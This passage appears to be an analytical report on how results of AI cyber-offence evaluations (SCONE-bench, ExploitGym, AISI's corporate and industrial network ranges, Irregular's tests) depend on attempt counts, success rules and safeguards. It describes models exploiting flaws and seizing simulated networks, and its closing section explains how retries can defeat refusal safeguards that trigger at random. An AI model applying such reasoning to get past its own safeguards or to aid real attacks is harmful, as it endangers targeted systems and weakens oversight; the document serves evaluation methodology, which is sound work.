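The totals imply that the model exploited 13 flaws under both setups and another 8 under only one. Chance probably explains some of those 8, since the model had only three attempts at each flaw under each setup. It failed all six attempts at the other 20 flaws, so many of them are likely to be much harder for this model.

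The same researchers used SCONE-bench to measure a different skill, with scores in dollars. A model looks for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money, and tries to steal the money in a simulation. The updated version has 12 contracts and counts the best of eight attempts at each. Mythos Preview scored $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Averaging the eight attempts would give a lower figure, perhaps far lower. If a model stole $10 million in one attempt at a contract and nothing in the other seven, its best result would be $10 million and its average $1.25 million.

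For attacks on smart contracts, the best result from repeated attempts seems a reasonable measure of danger, because an attacker can usually rehearse on a local copy of the blockchain, see how much each attack would steal, and carry out only the most profitable one. The real theft may still fail, for example if somebody has changed the contract in the meantime.

A finished exploit also has its own success rate. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, so reliable ones are worth more. For one V8 flaw, the publicly known exploits depended on luck, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. An attacker with only one chance to use an exploit can therefore still benefit from many attempts at writing it, as long as the final version is reliable.

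The rule for what counts as success can matter as much as the number of attempts. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks (17%) when only attacks through the task's intended flaw counted, and on 226 (25%) when capturing the flag through any flaw counted. For Opus 4.6, the number more than doubled, from 15 to 36. The stricter count is better for measuring whether a model can exploit a given flaw, but an attacker would accept any route that worked.

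### Results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results for both single and repeated attempts on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code). The right-hand column below shows the calculated result for four independent attempts if every task were equally difficult.

| Model | One attempt | Within four attempts | Four attempts at equally difficult tasks |
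|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96% |

Astra leads by about 30 points on either measure, so the ranking doesn't change. Three more attempts removed 93% of Astra's failures but only 29% of Sol's. Astra's failures were mostly due to chance, whereas most of Sol's were on tasks it rarely or never solves.

Four attempts with Sol solve fewer tasks than one attempt with Astra, which matters to an attacker who can get only Sol, the older model. If the failure rate kept falling along a power law, Sol would need about 190 attempts per task to match Astra's 88% success rate. Two data points are a very weak basis for this forecast, and if Sol can't do the remaining tasks at all, no number of attempts will be enough.

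OpenAI also notes that its published scores are the highest from any effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. This is a sensible way to look for the limits of a model's ability, because a real attacker can also choose the best setting. But taking the highest of several noisy scores biases the result upwards. If three settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest will be about 2.5 points too high on average.

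Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports both average success rates and counts of tasks solved at least once. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol, and it solved nine of the ten at least once. Since it never solved the tenth, it must have succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts at the other nine. An attacker with one attempt at a scenario would have a 59% chance of success on average, while one who can retry freely could expect to complete nine scenarios, and perhaps the tenth.

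Estimating how likely Astra would be to succeed at the tenth requires knowing how many times it failed, but the text of Irregular's article does not include that number. Three failures would be very little evidence about its success rate, while 300 would indicate a rate of no more than about 1%.

Irregular's shorter tasks raise a similar difficulty. Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once. Its average success was 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, so the two unsolved tasks must be in the third category, evading detection, where it averaged 52%. Sol averaged 94%, 85% and 51% in the same categories. Its first two averages are high enough that it may also have solved every network and exploitation task at least once. If so, Astra's lead on those tasks would disappear for an attacker who can retry.

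Whether one model outperforms another can depend on how many attempts each gets. Anthropic writes in its summary of the tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the reported cyber evaluations. That may hold for any number of attempts, but readers need the success counts for each task to check.

### Recalculating AISI's range results

AISI reports how many attempts it made and how many completed the range, which is enough to calculate every measure for any k up to the number of attempts. The next table does this for ten attempts. The last column shows the values of p compatible with each result at 95% confidence. If there were no successes, it shows only an upper limit.

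| Completed | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@5 | pass@10 | pass^2 | Compatible values of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Up to 26% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 38% | 78% | 100% | 2% | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 53% | 92% | 100% | 7% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 26% to 88% |

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview took over the corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. A report could give this result as 30%, 92% or 100%, and each figure would be correct for a different attacker. An attacker with one attempt at a network like this one has a 30% chance of taking it over, while an attacker with five independent attempts has a 92% chance.

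The larger percentages are less certain than they look. If p is 7%, the lowest value compatible with the result, five attempts would produce at least one success only 29% of the time, and ten attempts would do so about half the time.

The table also shows how much one success can matter. News reports differ on how many times GPT-5.5 completed the same network. gentic.news reports 2 completions in 10 attempts, while *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports 3. Depending on which is right, pass@1 is 20% or 30%, and pass@5 is 78% or 92%. The "solved at least once" result is the same for both counts.

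In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview raised the count from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Pass@1 doubled and pass@10 didn't change, but neither measure describes the change very well. If the two versions were equally capable, nine successes in twenty attempts would split at least this unevenly between them about 37% of the time, so the doubling alone is weak evidence of improvement. The newer version's completions of the industrial control range, which no earlier model had managed, make a real improvement more likely.

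Results with no successes need the most careful interpretation. No model before Mythos Preview had completed the corporate network, but some had fewer attempts than others. AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex each had only five at that budget. Five failures in five attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, compared with 26% for ten failures in ten attempts.

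Comparing models by whether they had solved the network "at least once" would favour those with more attempts. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting pass@5 for every model. AISI also plots the lowest and highest number of steps each model completed, but that range likewise tends to widen with more attempts.

Partial progress helps distinguish between models with a pass@10 estimate of zero. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. A model that regularly gets halfway is probably more likely to succeed occasionally than one that stops after two steps.

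On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, averaged over five attempts at each task with up to 50 million tokens. That average is consistent with a pass@5 anywhere from 73% to 99.9%. A single estimate would require the number of successes on each task.

### When the measure hardly matters

The results on Zero Energy, the AISI range with stronger defences and no planted way in, depend much less on the choice of measure. GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 runs, so its estimated pass@1, pass@12 and pass^12 are all 100%. GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 runs that finished. Thesis9 explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. If that run counted as a failure, pass@1 would be 92% and pass@2 would still be 100%.

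GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so its estimates are all zero. If it also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 22%, and at that rate at least one of five attempts would succeed 71% of the time. AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Sol did clearly worse than the Astra models on any measure, but its zeros don't show that it is harmless to a similar network.

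The published cost of these attacks depends much more on the choice of measure. Headlines quoted GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, also gives the medians, which were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The $50 figure is the lowest cost from 12 runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost is more than three times as high, and an attacker can't know in advance which run will be cheap.

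AISI's caveats mostly concern the network, so more attempts wouldn't resolve them. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left an attacker fewer ways in but less to search. Because of the setup error, the models in effect began with a foothold inside the network, though they had no passwords. AISI plans to test entry from outside and movement from a foothold separately in the next version. It describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models may be able to attack harder networks.

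### Whether safety frameworks specify the number of attempts

OpenAI's capability thresholds don't specify a success rate or a number of attempts. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI described the second route, which also lacks both numbers, when it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra.

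Official guidance also leaves the choice of k open. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commit to rigorous evaluations and to drawing out a model's abilities as thoroughly as realistic misusers could. Neither the code nor the 2025 draft guidance on misuse of AI models from NIST, the US standards institute, sets a number of attempts. A single number for every test would be a poor rule, because a reasonable k for an offline exploit would be far too large for an attack on a monitored bank. But the EU principle does give developers a way to choose k, since a result that counts only one attempt doesn't match the abilities of a realistic misuser who could make 500.

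AISI's results show how the choice of measure could determine whether a developer has to strengthen its safeguards. This could happen if the developer had agreed to do so when a model could complete the corporate and industrial ranges, but had not decided how often the model must succeed.

| Rule | Corporate network | Industrial control system |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in ten attempts | Met in April 2026 | Met in May 2026 |
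| Success in at least half of attempts | Met in May 2026 | Not met by May 2026 |
| Success in at least nine of ten attempts | Not met by May 2026 | Not met by May 2026 |

The model's ability is the same in every row. On the corporate network, choosing one of the top two rules over the other would have delayed the safeguards by about a month. That is significant because a new version can double the success rate in that time.

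The choice made no practical difference to whether the Astra models counted as Critical. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's rating, particularly under the route that involves planning a new attack. Twelve successes in twelve runs would satisfy any of these rules. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI's November system card also places both GPT-6.2 models at Critical. The number of attempts matters most for earlier models, which rarely succeed. An evaluator who makes many attempts may see a success, while one who requires most attempts to succeed will notice nothing until a much later model.

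The number of attempts can also matter when a threshold concerns many targets. Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a test on real software and hardware without planted flaws, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra solved none in the hardest category, "Elite", and Irregular concludes that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Yet experts working with OpenAI found that Astra could break into hardened browsers and operating systems. The two evaluations may have differed in their targets, their standards for "hardened", the amount of expert guidance and the number of times Astra tried. Readers can't tell which of these differences explain the results without knowing how much effort went into each failure.

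### What evaluators need to publish

The most useful addition to a published score is the number of attempts and successes for each task. If the tasks are secret, evaluators can instead publish how many tasks had no successes, how many had one, and so on.

| Successes in ten attempts | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 |

A reader can use these five rows to calculate that pass@1 is 45%, pass@5 is 60%, pass^5 is 38% and the share of tasks solved at least once is 70%. They can also see that 12 tasks remain unsolved after ten attempts, and can fit a curve to forecast success at larger k. A reader given only the headline figure of 45% could do none of this. Evaluators should also report which tasks share a network or rely on the same flaw, since the Firefox results show that 50 nominal tasks can amount to only a few distinct ones.

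Evaluators should report the limit on each attempt alongside the number of attempts and successes, because zero successes in ten attempts at 10 million tokens each is a different finding from zero in ten at 100 million. AISI's chart captions are a good example, giving the number of runs and the token limit for each model. If an evaluator tried several effort settings or agent programs and reported the best, it should also report how many it tried and, ideally, all their scores.

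Readers need the total spent on all attempts at a task, including failures, to calculate the expected cost per success. A median or a fastest run can't replace that total. Token counts are also worth publishing, because readers can use them to recalculate the cost when a provider changes its prices.

Evaluators should also describe the rule for success and how often the grader wrongly passes or fails an attempt. ExploitGym's counts of 157 and 226 are both accurate, but they use different rules. A reader who sees only one might compare it with another model's count under a different rule and wrongly attribute the gap to the models.

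Finally, results depend on whether the model's safeguards were active. OpenAI and AISI both ran their main hacking tests on Astra without the protections that public users face. Suppose a model solves 88% of tasks without safeguards, but with them it refuses 95% of attempts at random. Its pass@1 would fall to 4.4%. If the provider allowed unlimited retries and the tasks were equally difficult, pass@50 would still be about 89%. If the model instead refused the same 95% of tasks every time, pass@k could not exceed 5% for any k. The two kinds of safeguard would produce almost the same score with one attempt per task, so an evaluator who wants to show that safeguards work has to repeat the attempts with them switched on.
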